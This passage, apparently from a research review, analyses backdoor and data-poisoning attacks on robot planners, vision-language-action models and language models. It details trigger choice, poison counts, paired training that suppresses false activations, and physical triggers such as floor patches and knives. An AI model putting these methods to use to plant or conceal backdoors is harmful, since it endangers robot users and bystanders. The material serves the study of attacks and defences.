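The zero case occurs, for example, when a classifier can only draw a straight boundary and ordinary data fill the whole region of possible inputs, because moving the boundary to suit the attacker then causes errors on ordinary data. Limiting the size of the weights can also help. In the example above, a cap that kept w near 1 would leave the trigger with an effect of about 0.1, too little to change most answers. Manoj and Blum prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If the trigger is no larger than the gap between the ordinary data and the boundary, a learner with suitably limited weights cannot fit the clean and poisoned examples perfectly, and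 that failure is a warning.

These theorems concern two-way classification. They assume that a perfect classifier exists and, for the main results, that training finds a model with no errors on its training data. They don't give a capacity figure for any neural planner, but they explain how a large network could learn a rare rule with almost no loss of performance on clean inputs. The small losses of clean performance in Xiong and Jagannathan's planners are consistent with that. Xiong and Jagannathan suggest that clean and triggered data may occupy perpendicular directions inside the network, as x₁ and x₂ do here, but they leave the question to future work.

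A model may not learn a hidden rule easily, even if it has room for one. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When 1% of the demonstrations were poisoned, the clean and poisoned examples pulled one model's shared weights in conflicting directions 68% of the time. Two earlier attack methods also reduced success on normal tasks by about 9 percentage points on average, although the clean success rates came from published evaluations that may have used different protocols.

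### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, look at the training data instead of the model's spare capacity. They treat a trigger as an ordinary feature, something in an image, such as a cat's ears, that training can link to an answer. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards "cat". In another, they left the training data unchanged. Ordinary training on ImageNet, a large photo collection, had already made a tennis ball such a strong cue that adding one to a picture could produce the answer "tennis ball".

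They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example changes the model. Let g(k) be the average output, on images with the feature, of models whose training data contain k examples of it. The strength at k is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A picture of a rare dog breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, while one more picture with sky in it changes very little. A trigger is like the rare breed because it seldom appears and always comes with the same answer. The formula does not include the feature's size in pixels.

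Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and relabelled those images. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The more poisoned images a model had trained on, the more strongly it favored the attacker's label when the square was present, while its output on clean images hardly changed.

The researchers also assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. An effective backdoor has almost no effect with no poisoned examples and a large effect when all the examples are poisoned, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't rule out an equally strong feature unrelated to the trigger. The assumption held in seven of their eight test settings. In the eighth, the data contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and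 the expected pattern appeared only when the researchers trained on smaller samples. They prove that a search can find the poisoned examples if the assumption holds and their estimates are accurate. The evidence that triggers are the strongest features comes from experiments on small image classifiers.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

In Manoj and Blum's theorems, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on how much clean data the owner adds. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of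 the training text.

The pattern also held when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further for a particular purpose. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor. But the number of poisoned examples needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in a language model that operates software tools, and in 161 training runs none succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Success became common at about 1,000. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

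None of this establishes that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough to backdoor a robot. Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours and write that more complex ones may need more data. Sending a robot along a planned route is much more complex than producing gibberish. Xiong and Jagannathan used 5% poisoning in all their experiments, so it is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters. Huang and colleagues redirected a real robot arm in 57.5% of trials with only two poisoned demonstrations per task, alongside 200 clean ones. But their attacker also controlled the training process, and a demonstration contains many images and actions, so it is not comparable to one document.

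The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how easily the model can learn the trigger. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated tests, using an ordinary object as the trigger led the robot arm to complete the attacker's task in 20.4% of trials. Optimising the object's appearance, size and position raised this to 86.4% with the same amount of poisoned data. More poisoned data can also make up for a weak trigger. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that did poorly with 1% of the data poisoned all became highly effective at about 5%. An attacker who can poison a lot of data therefore has the most freedom in choosing a trigger.

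### Inside a backdoored robot model

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trigger does inside two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA. Such models divide an image into small squares and process them in a series of layers. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each square's information contributes to the result.

In the early layers, the attention maps looked nearly the same with and without the trigger. In the deeper layers, attention moved from the object the robot was supposed to handle to the trigger. This would explain why the robot still performs well when the trigger is absent. The early layers would process every scene in the usual way, and the planted rule would take effect only later. The model's internal representations of the trigger also formed a tight cluster right beside those of normal image squares.

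The evidence has limits. An attention map shows where the weights are high, but it does not prove that those weights caused the action. Erasing the suspicious squares restored the correct action in about 74% of triggered trials with one model, but erasing them also removes the trigger from the image, so any explanation of the backdoor would predict this result. The main tests used a checkerboard that filled 10% of the camera's view and poisoned 30% of the training data, and neither amount is slight. The robots were arms and humanoids doing tasks such as grasping a can. Xiong and Jagannathan did not look for a similar shift in their planners.

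Huang and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence that attention matters. The arm completed the attacker's task in 51.4% of trials when they optimised the trigger only to produce the attacker's actions, and in 74.8% when they also optimised it to draw the model's attention. Still, a backdoor can work without an obvious shift in attention. *Phantasia* (2026) describes a backdoored model whose attention map looks normal even though it answers a question chosen by the attacker, using objects that really are in the picture.

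### How one changed number redirects a route

A small change in the network's output can have a large effect in a path planner because the planner chooses between routes. Suppose an A* search comes to a fork where the first cell on each branch costs 4 to reach. The network correctly estimates the remaining cost as 10 on the left and 12 on the right.

| | Left branch | Right branch | Branch A* explores |
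|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 12 = 16 | Left |
| Trigger present | 4 + 13 = 17 | 4 + 12 = 16 | Right |

Without the trigger, the search goes left. As it advances, the cost so far rises and the estimated remaining cost falls by the same amount, so the total stays at 14 until the goal. With the trigger, the network's estimate for the left branch rises from 10 to 13, which brings that branch's total to 17. The search goes right instead, where the total stays at 16, and reaches the goal without returning to the left branch. Raising a single estimate by 3 therefore changes every position on the path after the fork.

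The trigger changes the route only if it raises the estimate enough. If it raised the left estimate only to 11, the totals would be 15 and 16, and the route would stay the same. The attacker needs an increase of more than 2 here, but on another map the gap might be 1 or 20. Training on many maps teaches the network to make a large enough change in each case.

A* guarantees a shortest path as long as its estimates never exceed the true remaining distance. An estimate of 13 for a branch with a true distance of 10 breaks that condition. The search still runs correctly and returns a valid path, but the path is 2 units longer than necessary.

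The trigger does not have to be near the fork. The network computes its estimates from the whole map, so a mark in one corner can change an estimate on the other side. In the sampling planner, moving one early position affects all the later proposals.

### Small errors on a moving robot

When a navigation policy drives the robot, one altered command changes every camera image that follows. A robot that turns 10 degrees off course is nearly 90 centimetres to the side of its intended route after 5 metres. At a junction, that could put it on the wrong path, and its normal path-following would then take it further away.

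This feedback can also undo the attack. In an open square, a policy that still has the right goal may steer back once the trigger is out of view. A brief trigger is enough if it takes the robot somewhere that normal driving will not bring it back from. Otherwise the planted behaviour has to continue for many steps.

Experiments with robot arms show that a slight change to the scene makes a robot fail much more often than it makes the robot do something specific. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, every attack method almost always made the arm approach the trigger object, but many attempts failed later. With one earlier method, the share of trials still on course fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. In another set of tasks, the same method made the arm fail the owner's task in 94.2% of trials but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

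The same difficulty applies to adversarial patches. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) optimised a patch on the situations the robot reached while the patch was affecting it. The printed patch made a real arm pick up the wrong object in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch made without this step. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance. On physical robots, smoothing of the movements can also partly compensate for bad decisions that would quickly cause failure in simulation, according to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025).

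### How small can a trigger be?

The first limit is how much detail the camera image contains. The corridor robot in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* has a 170-degree camera, and its policy receives an image of 96 by 96 pixels. If those 170 degrees span the width of the image, each pixel covers about 1.8 degrees. An upright object 10 centimetres wide is then about three pixels across at a distance of 1 metre and one pixel across at 3 metres. A flat mark on the floor covers even less of the image because the camera views it at a shallow angle. If the camera is half a metre above the floor, a mark 10 centimetres long and 3 metres away would be well under one pixel high. A sharper camera helps only if the software does not shrink the image before the network receives it.

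Faint or tiny triggers are also less reliable in purely digital tests. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, triggers 5 or 10 pixels wide succeeded less often than larger ones. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) spread a faint pattern over the image. When the pattern changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, the background obscured it and the attack failed. At a limit of 16, the pattern activated the backdoor more consistently.

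A larger object can still work as a trigger when image quality drops somewhat. Mild blurring reduced the success rate of Huang and colleagues' attack from 86.4% to 72.6%, and image compression reduced it to 75.2%. Success on the normal task also fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, so worse control of the arm probably caused part of the drop. Lighting is a separate problem because shade, street lamps and wet ground change the colours that a camera records. An attacker can train the backdoor to tolerate such changes, but it must then respond to a wider range of images, which may include more harmless objects.

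In language models, training can make a backdoor quite selective. Souly and colleagues found that their models usually behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger. In *SilentCall*, clean examples kept the backdoor from activating at the wrong time. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models reacted to no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. Unlike a phrase, which is either present or not, a physical object can look like a trigger from one side and not from another.

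Accidental triggers may also be common in models that nobody has tampered with. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that in one round of the TrojAI programme, up to 40% of 552 clean models had natural features that were hard to distinguish from planted backdoors.

Even rare false activations are a problem for an attacker, because a working robot passes so many objects. Suppose a delivery robot passes 300 things a day that look vaguely like the trigger, and the backdoor reacts to one in 1,000. The robot would go astray about twice a week with no attacker present, and its owner would have camera recordings to compare.

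## What kinds of object can serve as a trigger?

An attacker needs a trigger that people will overlook and that the robot will rarely meet by chance, and these requirements conflict. A yoga ball wouldn't look suspicious in a living room, but some living rooms already have one, so it may activate the backdoor when no attacker is involved. A strange printed pattern would almost never appear by accident, but somebody might notice it and remove it.

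### A yoga ball, a painting and a door

In *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (2024), He, Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in software agents that follow written directions through a building. The buildings come from Matterport3D, a collection of photographic scans of real houses. At each step, the agent stands at one of a set of fixed points, receives pictures of its surroundings, and chooses whether to jump to a neighbouring point or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the place the directions describe.

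The triggers were a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door, all already in the test houses when the scanning team photographed the houses. During training, the researchers pasted a photograph of the object at random positions into pictures of 61 other houses. The attacker therefore needs a photograph of the object, or an object to leave in the building, but does not need to know the building. The trained agent was supposed to stop when it reached the real object, whatever its directions were.

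Pasting images of a trigger object into training photographs saves the attacker a lot of work. Wenger and colleagues found that face-recognition models trained on digitally added sunglasses and bandanas also reacted to real ones. For common objects, pasting may be unnecessary. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) showed that public photo collections already contain objects that can serve as triggers if an attacker changes the labels on the right pictures.

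### Why "stop when you see it" was not enough

The agents in He and colleagues' study have an image encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. A second network combines the features with the directions and picks a move. The obvious way to plant the backdoor is to train the agent on correct routes as usual, but change the correct answer to "stop" whenever the trigger is in view. With the yoga ball as the trigger, this worked in 75% of tests. The encoder had never learned to pick out the ball, so the features of pictures with it overlapped with those of ordinary pictures.

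The researchers then retrained the encoder. They took the features that a text encoder produces for the word "Stop" and trained the image encoder to give similar features to any picture with the trigger in it. The quantity to reduce was

L_anchor = 1 − cos(f_trigger, f_Stop)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss is zero when a picture of the ball has the same direction as "Stop".

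An encoder can also make this loss zero by giving every picture the features of "Stop", with or without the ball, and that is roughly what happened. Success at ordinary navigation fell to 40%, and the agent stopped at the trigger in only 2% of tests. The second network still had to learn when to stop, but it could no longer tell pictures with the ball from pictures without it. Most steps in training call for a move, so it probably learned to keep moving even though every picture resembled "Stop".

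A second loss prevented the collapse. For each clean picture, it compares the features from the retrained encoder with those from the original:

L_consistency = 1 − cos(f_original, f_retrained)

Suppose the original features of an empty hallway are at right angles to "Stop". Moving them all the way to "Stop" would now add 1 to the loss, while leaving them unchanged would add nothing. The total loss is therefore lowest when only the features of pictures that contain the trigger move. With both losses, the agent stopped at the ball in every test and navigated as well as before.

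The last stage of training for agents of this kind is usually reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching the goal. Stopping beside a yoga ball halfway along the route does not help them reach it, and attack success fell to 73%. He and colleagues therefore changed the reward so that, when the trigger was in view, the agent gained a fixed amount for stopping and lost a fixed amount for moving on. Otherwise, it received the normal reward.

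| Training | Goals reached, no trigger | Stopped at the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation, no backdoor | 56.09% | Not reported |
| "Stop" as the answer when the trigger is in view | 57.34% | 75% |
| The same, plus the anchor loss | 40.05% | 2% |
| The same, plus the consistency loss | 56.04% | 100% |
| Then reinforcement learning, normal reward | 66.52% | 73% |
| Then reinforcement learning, changed reward | 66.18% | 100% |

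The full method reached 100% attack success with all three objects, on two different agents, with and without reinforcement learning. In the main tests, the researchers poisoned 20% of the training data. When they poisoned only 5%, attack success for the yoga ball was still 100% after imitation alone and 94% after reinforcement learning. Changing the colours, brightness or contrast of the pictures made no difference. Written directions that emphasised going past the ball did not override the trigger either.

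In another test, the researchers pasted a picture of the yoga ball at a random point on each of 99 routes through houses the agent had never seen. The agent stopped 97% of the time. This test covered many more places than the tests with the real ball, but it used the same sort of pasted picture that the agent had trained on.

### What the 100% rests on

He and colleagues describe the tests with scanned objects as attacks in "physical space", but no robot moved through the houses. The agent saw each object only from the scanning camera's positions and in the lighting on the day of the scan.

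The researchers also steered the agent along the correct route until it reached the object, so every test included the trigger. An agent navigating on its own would sometimes miss the object. Even after reinforcement learning, these agents failed to reach about a third of their goals.

The yoga ball tests used 52 pairs of routes and directions. People wrote 12 of the sets of directions, and ChatGPT produced the other 40 by rewording them. The dataset normally has three human-written sets for each route, so the 52 tests may cover as few as four routes past one ball in one house. A perfect score on so few routes is weaker evidence than a perfect score on 52 different ones. The painting and the door had 117 and 104 tests, with a similar share of rewordings.

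He and colleagues do not report how often a clean agent stops at the same points. The rate is probably low, because the agent with the collapsed encoder stopped there only 2% of the time, but that agent barely functioned. A clean agent would also stop there if one of the routes ended near the trigger.

Clean performance was close to normal except with the yoga ball after reinforcement learning. In that case, one agent finished an average of 5.85 metres from its goal, compared with 3.70 metres for the clean agent, although both reached about the same share of goals. The paper does not comment on the difference. It may be a misprint, since the other two objects had no such effect.

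Stopping was the only behaviour that He and colleagues tested, and they list this as a limitation. It is also about the easiest behaviour to plant in a moving robot, because it takes a single decision.

### An object that starts a plan

In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes an agent carry out a multi-step plan. Their agents are vision-language models, which handle both images and text, and they do chores in simulated homes. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, a written history of the task so far and the current camera image. It replies with one action, such as moving to the refrigerator.

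In one simulator, the trigger is a kitchen knife, and the attacker's plan is for the agent to pick it up and put it on the sofa. In the other, the trigger is a vase, which the agent picks up and drops on the floor. Successful attacks took nine steps on average. The agent is meant to behave normally until the object first comes into view, then follow the attacker's plan even if the object later disappears from the image. The model receives no earlier images, so it presumably relies on the written history to continue the plan.

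Zhan and colleagues first trained their models on a mix of normal tasks and demonstrations of the attack. The models learned the attack but often started it at the wrong time. One model showed signs of the backdoor in 81.3% of the tests without a vase.

The researchers corrected this with paired examples. They ran an agent until the knife came into view, then removed the knife and replayed the same actions. This produced two images with the same instruction and history, one with the knife and one without. Training made the attacker's action more likely and the normal action less likely for the image with the knife, and did the reverse for the image without it.

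Pairing matters because separate examples contain other clues. If most attack demonstrations take place in certain kitchens, for example, a model may learn to start the plan in those kitchens. In a pair, only the knife differs, so the model can use nothing else to choose between the two actions.

| Model and trigger | False activation, without and with pairs | Attack success, without and with pairs | Normal tasks completed, with pairs |
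|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, knife | 7.0% → 0% | 47.6% → 77.9% | 18% |
| InternVL3, knife | 50.0% → 0% | 46.5% → 74.1% | 23% |
| Qwen2-VL, vase | 22.5% → 0% | 40.2% → 59.2% | 34% |
| InternVL3, vase | 81.3% → 0% | 69.0% → 80.8% | 26% |

The abstract's "up to 80%" is therefore the best of four results, and the lowest is 59.2%. Zhan and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, but without paired examples, because OpenAI's training service did not support them with images. Attack success for that model was 32.4% for the knife and 55.8% for the vase.

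Recognising the object and carrying out the plan were separate skills. When the researchers skipped the first stage of training and used only the paired examples, the knife backdoor started at almost exactly the right moments, with no false activations. But the agent completed the attacker's plan in at most 67.6% of tests and only 3 or 4% of its normal tasks.

Even the fully trained agents completed only 18 to 34% of ordinary tasks, about the same as agents with no backdoor. They did much better at the attacker's task, which stayed the same while the user's tasks varied. A household robot would have to be more reliable than this to sell, and the experiments don't show how well the method would work on such a robot.

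All the tests took place in simulation. The simulator used for the knife tests draws boxes around objects in its images, which helps the model find them. The simulator used for the vase tests has no boxes, and most failed attacks there happened because the agent did not react at all, for instance when the vase was small or partly hidden. With the knife, the agent more often started the plan but then failed to grasp something or faced the wrong way.

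Earlier work on driving supports pairing each triggered image with a matching image without the trigger. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, trained models that look at a road scene and recommend an action. The triggers were a traffic cone, a balloon, a football, a rose and a fire hydrant, and the planted advice was to brake or accelerate suddenly. False activation was between 0 and 3.7% with paired images and at least 96.3% without them. This comparison is more extreme than the one in BEAT because the models without paired images were trained on triggered images alone.

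Ni and colleagues found that the wording of the planted advice was a second cause of false activation. When they used one fixed sentence for every triggered image, the models gave the bad advice in 35 to 83% of ordinary scenes, even with matching images. When another language model adapted the advice to each scene, this fell to about 1% or less. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the fixed sentence.

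### Common objects and accidental activation

Zhan and colleagues' false activation rates of zero cover only scenes without a knife or vase. In a home where the owner has a knife, the robot could carry it to the sofa on its first day, and the owner would send the robot back. The usual definition doesn't count this as a false activation, because the trigger is present, but the outcome is just as bad for the attacker.

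The planted behaviour responded to a whole category of object. Vases that looked different from one another set it off, and so did a partly visible vase. Knives activated the backdoor 92.3% of the time in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways, although no training scene had a knife in any of those places. An attacker could therefore use any knife to activate the backdoor, and so could anyone else.

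Zhan and colleagues used 100 object-free scenarios in each simulator. Even zero false activations in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or roughly one wrong plan in every 33 tasks.

He et al. used a door as the trigger, and their results show that a backdoor can respond to a more specific object. Every house has doors, and the researchers tested clean performance in the houses without the trigger door. An agent that stopped at every door would have failed nearly everywhere. The backdoored agent reached 65.93% of its goals, compared with 65.90% for the clean agent, so it must have learned to recognise something about that one door. It is unknown whether another door of the same design would also have stopped it.

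Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of look-alikes in *FlipVLA*. They gave a simulated robot arm a backdoor that makes it fail at its task when a red mug is in view, then showed it other objects. Without a trigger, the arm succeeded about 98% of the time.

| Object in view | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Red mug (the trigger) | 0–2% |
| Orange mug | 65–83% |
| Purple mug | 81–94% |
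| Green, blue, yellow or cyan mug | 92–99% |
| Red object of another shape | 81–100% |
| Blue mug beside a red box or capsule | 94–95% |

The backdoor depended on colour and shape together in the same object. It was not completely selective, so an orange mug could set it off by accident. With one in view, the arm failed up to 35% of the time, even though Zhao and colleagues had tuned the backdoor to ignore orange mugs, among other objects. Size mattered less, since a red mug half as large still gave an attack success rate of 81%.

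Position also made little difference. The red mug worked at all eight places where Zhao and colleagues put it, and *BadVLA* (2025) reports high attack success wherever the trigger was. In that study, larger triggers worked better but were easier to see. A backdoor in a moving robot has to tolerate changes in the trigger's size and position, even though this tolerance causes more accidental matches.

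A trigger can be a particular state of a common object, which is rarer than the object itself. *FlowHijack* (2026) proposes an inverted cup or an open drawer as a trigger, or a detail such as a wristwatch or a plaid shirt on a person in view. An attacker can turn a cup upside down without bringing anything into the building. But people leave drawers open every day, and a robot on a pavement would pass many plaid shirts.

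Relations between objects offer even more possible triggers, but they are harder to control. *CIS-BA* (2025) used interactions between objects as a trigger for object-detection software, and reports that these interactions easily drift towards the edge of what counts as the trigger, so the attack may fail or go off by mistake. Zhan and colleagues considered triggers such as two objects appearing together or an apple falling to the ground, but began with single objects because more complicated events make reliable activation much harder.

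Another way to avoid accidental triggering is to require two conditions at once. In one attack from *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a robot arm must start in a certain pose and its camera images must contain a faint added pattern. The training data include examples with only one condition, in which the arm behaves normally. If each condition occurred by chance once in 1,000 tasks, independently of the other, both would occur together once in a million. However, the attacker has to arrange both conditions, and here one of them requires altering the camera images.

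A robot is unlikely to come across the printed floor patches in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* by chance, but a person may well notice them. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used objects that are common in industrial workspaces and placed them near the edge of the camera's view. These objects blend in well, but one can end up in the same place without an attacker putting it there.

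### Triggers that a camera may miss

A trigger does not have to be an object. In one of its simulated tasks, *When the World Lies* compared a bright patch, a change in the colour of the robot's own body, a blue tint over the whole view and random noise. All of them worked, except when the noise was too faint for the model to distinguish the image from an ordinary one. Triggers can also come through a robot's other sensors.

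In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) used the feel of the ground as a trigger. They simulated a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in a room with a green ball and a blue cylinder that stood in for a person. In some runs, the floor also had a patch of small stones or low spikes. A vision-language model chose where the robot went next, using a map, a list of recognised objects and a summary of the forces on the robot's feet. After the robot crossed the patch, the backdoored model was supposed to send it towards the "person". Someone watching the camera images would see only rough ground.

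The forces on a walking robot's feet change with every step, so a high reading means little by itself. The software keeps an estimate of the usual readings on flat ground and flags departures from it. Starting, stopping, rubbing against a wall and bumping into things also cause departures. In the runs with the patch, 846 of the 970 samples that Zhang and colleagues collected were false alarms of this kind. The researchers kept the normal destination for these and used the attacker's destination only for the 124 samples from the patch. The false alarms served the same purpose as the knife-free images in BEAT.

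The backdoor activated in 61 of 80 tests with the patch (76.25%). It stayed inactive in 74 of 80 false-alarm tests (92.5%) and in 79 of 80 samples of normal walking.

These figures look less favourable to the attacker given how often false alarms occur. The test had equal numbers of real triggers and false alarms, but the runs with the patch produced almost seven false alarms for each real trigger. At the measured rates, the 124 real triggers would cause about 95 activations and the 846 false alarms about 63. Roughly 40% of all activations would then be accidental, and in a building with no patch, every activation would be accidental.

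Zhang and colleagues argue that the true success rate may be higher than 76.25%, because the model has several chances to react as a robot crosses the patch. This is reasonable, but repetition also makes accidental activation more likely. If each false alarm has a 7.5% chance of activating the backdoor, and the chances are independent, ten false alarms have a 54% chance of activating it at least once.

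It is also uncertain how much the model relied on signals from the robot's feet. The researchers judged whether an alarm was real mainly by checking whether the robot had been on the patch, and the model had a map. Unless the patch moved between runs, which the paper does not report, the model could have learned the patch's location instead of how it felt underfoot. The paper describes the test samples as held out from training, but all 124 patch samples collected went into training, and the paper does not explain where the 80 patch samples in the test came from.

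The 240 tests used recorded data and checked only the destination the model chose. In full simulations, the robot turned towards the cylinder after crossing the patch, but Zhang and colleagues present these runs as demonstrations and give no success rate. Widely spaced stones in the patch may not produce a clear signal, and tall or crowded ones can make the robot fall over. The researchers have not yet tried the attack on a real robot.

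If a model can learn where a patch is, the location alone may work as a trigger, without the patch. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) uses a location to trigger an attack on a simulated two-wheeled robot that checks stock in a shop and returns regularly to a charging station. The attack adds a much smaller network beside the one that drives the robot. This network receives the robot's position, heading and goal and outputs a single number, m. The system multiplies both wheel speeds by m, which is close to 1 almost everywhere, so the robot usually drives normally.

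The trigger was a 20-by-20-centimetre square around the charging point. In one version, the wheel-speed multiplier m fell to 0 inside the square, and the robot stopped about 9 centimetres short of the charger, which would look like an ordinary fault. In the other, m rose to 10 and the wheels suddenly turned ten times as fast. The tested trigger used only position, but the small network could also learn to require a particular heading or goal.

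The backdoor was less well hidden in the second version. Outside the square, m differed from 1 by an average of 3.4% of its full range of 1 to 10, or about 0.3, which is equivalent to wheel speeds 30% too high. Most of this error probably came from just outside the square, where m had already started to rise. Each version appears to have been tested on only one journey.

A place has advantages as a trigger because the attacker leaves nothing behind and no camera can record it, but the attacker must know the robot's map well enough to pick out a spot 20 centimetres wide. The charging point is a poor choice for a backdoor that is meant to stay hidden, since the robot would fail at its first recharge, quite possibly while the owner was still testing it. The backdoor would stay hidden for longer if the trigger were a spot the robot seldom visits, or the charging point combined with an unusual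 goal.

The trigger can also come from the robot's own body. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the joint angles at which a robot arm begins its task, and reports that this trigger is more stable than a visual one and harder to notice. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) uses the robot's recent movements, such as a clockwise turn, then a sidestep right, then a sidestep left. A short sequence like this can easily occur by accident. If a robot chose at random among six movements, any particular sequence of three would occur about five times in every 1,000 moves.

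## Does the trigger still work on a real robot?

The trigger can still work on a real robot, at least indoors and at low speed. In the main test on a driving robot, a printed patch on the floor set off the planted behaviour in 83.5% of trials. Three older attack methods worked in 21.3% to 57.0% of trials on the same robot.

### From edited pixels to an object on the floor

A trigger added by editing pixels, like Xiong and Jagannathan's white square, is identical every time, but a physical object's appearance changes in the images from a moving robot's camera. As the robot approaches a patch on the floor, the patch grows and moves down the image, and any turn shifts it sideways. The light also changes, and a leaf or someone's foot may cover part of the patch.

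The shallow viewing angle also makes the patch look flatter. To a camera 20 centimetres above the floor, a square patch half a metre ahead appears about 37% as tall as it is wide.

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, tested how moving a trigger or changing its brightness affects an attack. They trained image classifiers to react to a small black and grey square in one corner of a picture. Moving the square two or three pixels in the test pictures cut attack success from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, while brightening them made little difference.

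Their pictures were only 32 pixels wide, but a robot's network often receives small images too. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the network receives an image 84 pixels wide, turning the camera 2 degrees shifts everything in the image by about three pixels.

Li, Zhai and colleagues fixed this by varying the trigger during training. They randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned pictures, so that the square appeared in different places and at slightly different sizes. Shrinking the test pictures by four pixels had reduced the original attack's success from 100% to less than 2%, but the new version still succeeded 100% of the time. They also printed some of the pictures, with the trigger already in them, and photographed the prints from near and far. The new version worked on all of the photographs and the original failed. This was a small test with flat prints, and nobody placed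 a separate object in a scene.

People who make adversarial patches had already used the same idea. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* describes a 2018 method that simulates rotation, scaling and blurring while it designs the pattern.

Photographs of real objects already contain much of this variation, which probably helps explain why everyday objects worked so well as triggers in the face-recognition experiments of Wenger and colleagues. Their volunteers wore the sunglasses, bandanas and stickers indoors and outdoors, against many backgrounds. The researchers also flipped, rotated and shifted the training pictures. The attacks remained highly effective when the researchers blurred or compressed the test photographs, or added noise. Sunglasses and bandanas, the two larger objects, sometimes kept working even when the damage made the model worse at recognising ordinary faces. With some of the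 smaller objects, the attack's success rate fell along with the model's accuracy on ordinary faces.

The trigger's position still mattered. When Wenger and colleagues moved the sunglasses off the face, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 81%, and for the bandana it fell from 98% to 72%. Earrings, the one object that had failed, worked in 99% of tests when they appeared on the face. So the object has to be where it can affect the network's output. The floor just ahead of a driving robot is a promising place, because the robot has to look there for obstacles.

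### A patch in front of a TurtleBot3

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, tested a backdoor on a robot that combines camera images with readings from other sensors and uses further software to check commands before the wheels turn. A face-recognition system lacks these extra steps, since it passes a photograph to a network and reports the answer.

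Their robot was a TurtleBot3 with a forward-facing colour camera and a LiDAR. The navigation policy receives the camera image, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and 36 distance readings from all around the robot. It returns a driving command. Standard navigation software then limits the speed, smooths sudden changes, avoids collisions and brakes in an emergency. The researchers write the command that the robot finally carries out as

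ã = C(π(o))

where o is the sensor data, π is the policy and C is the safety software. They left that software on in every real test, and they counted an attack as successful only if the robot actually performed the planted behaviour. They call the loss of a planted behaviour in this last stage "attenuation".

The policies trained in a simulator, where 5% of the training steps were poisoned. Each poisoned image had a 16-by-16-pixel patch near the bottom, covering 3.6% of the image's area but 19% of its width. The planted behaviours were turning left, turning right, driving straight towards an obstacle and stopping completely.

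To test their method, DGBA, the researchers had a real robot drive around an obstacle from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In the attack trials, they put a printed patch on the floor in front of the obstacle and varied the direction the robot faced at the start. They ran all the tests with policies from two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO.

| Attack method | Goals reached without patch, PPO | Attack success, PPO | Goals reached without patch, TRPO | Attack success, TRPO |
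|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | Not reported | 93.4% | Not reported |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

DGBA had the highest attack success against both PPO and TRPO, and it reduced clean performance by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang, Ye and colleagues attribute the lower success against TRPO to its greater robustness. But TrojDRL did better against TRPO than against PPO, so robustness can't be the whole explanation.

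A flat patch does not show up in LiDAR readings. The LiDAR therefore still reports an obstacle ahead, and a backdoored policy must learn to follow the patch in spite of that report. (The same disagreement between sensors could help a defender.)

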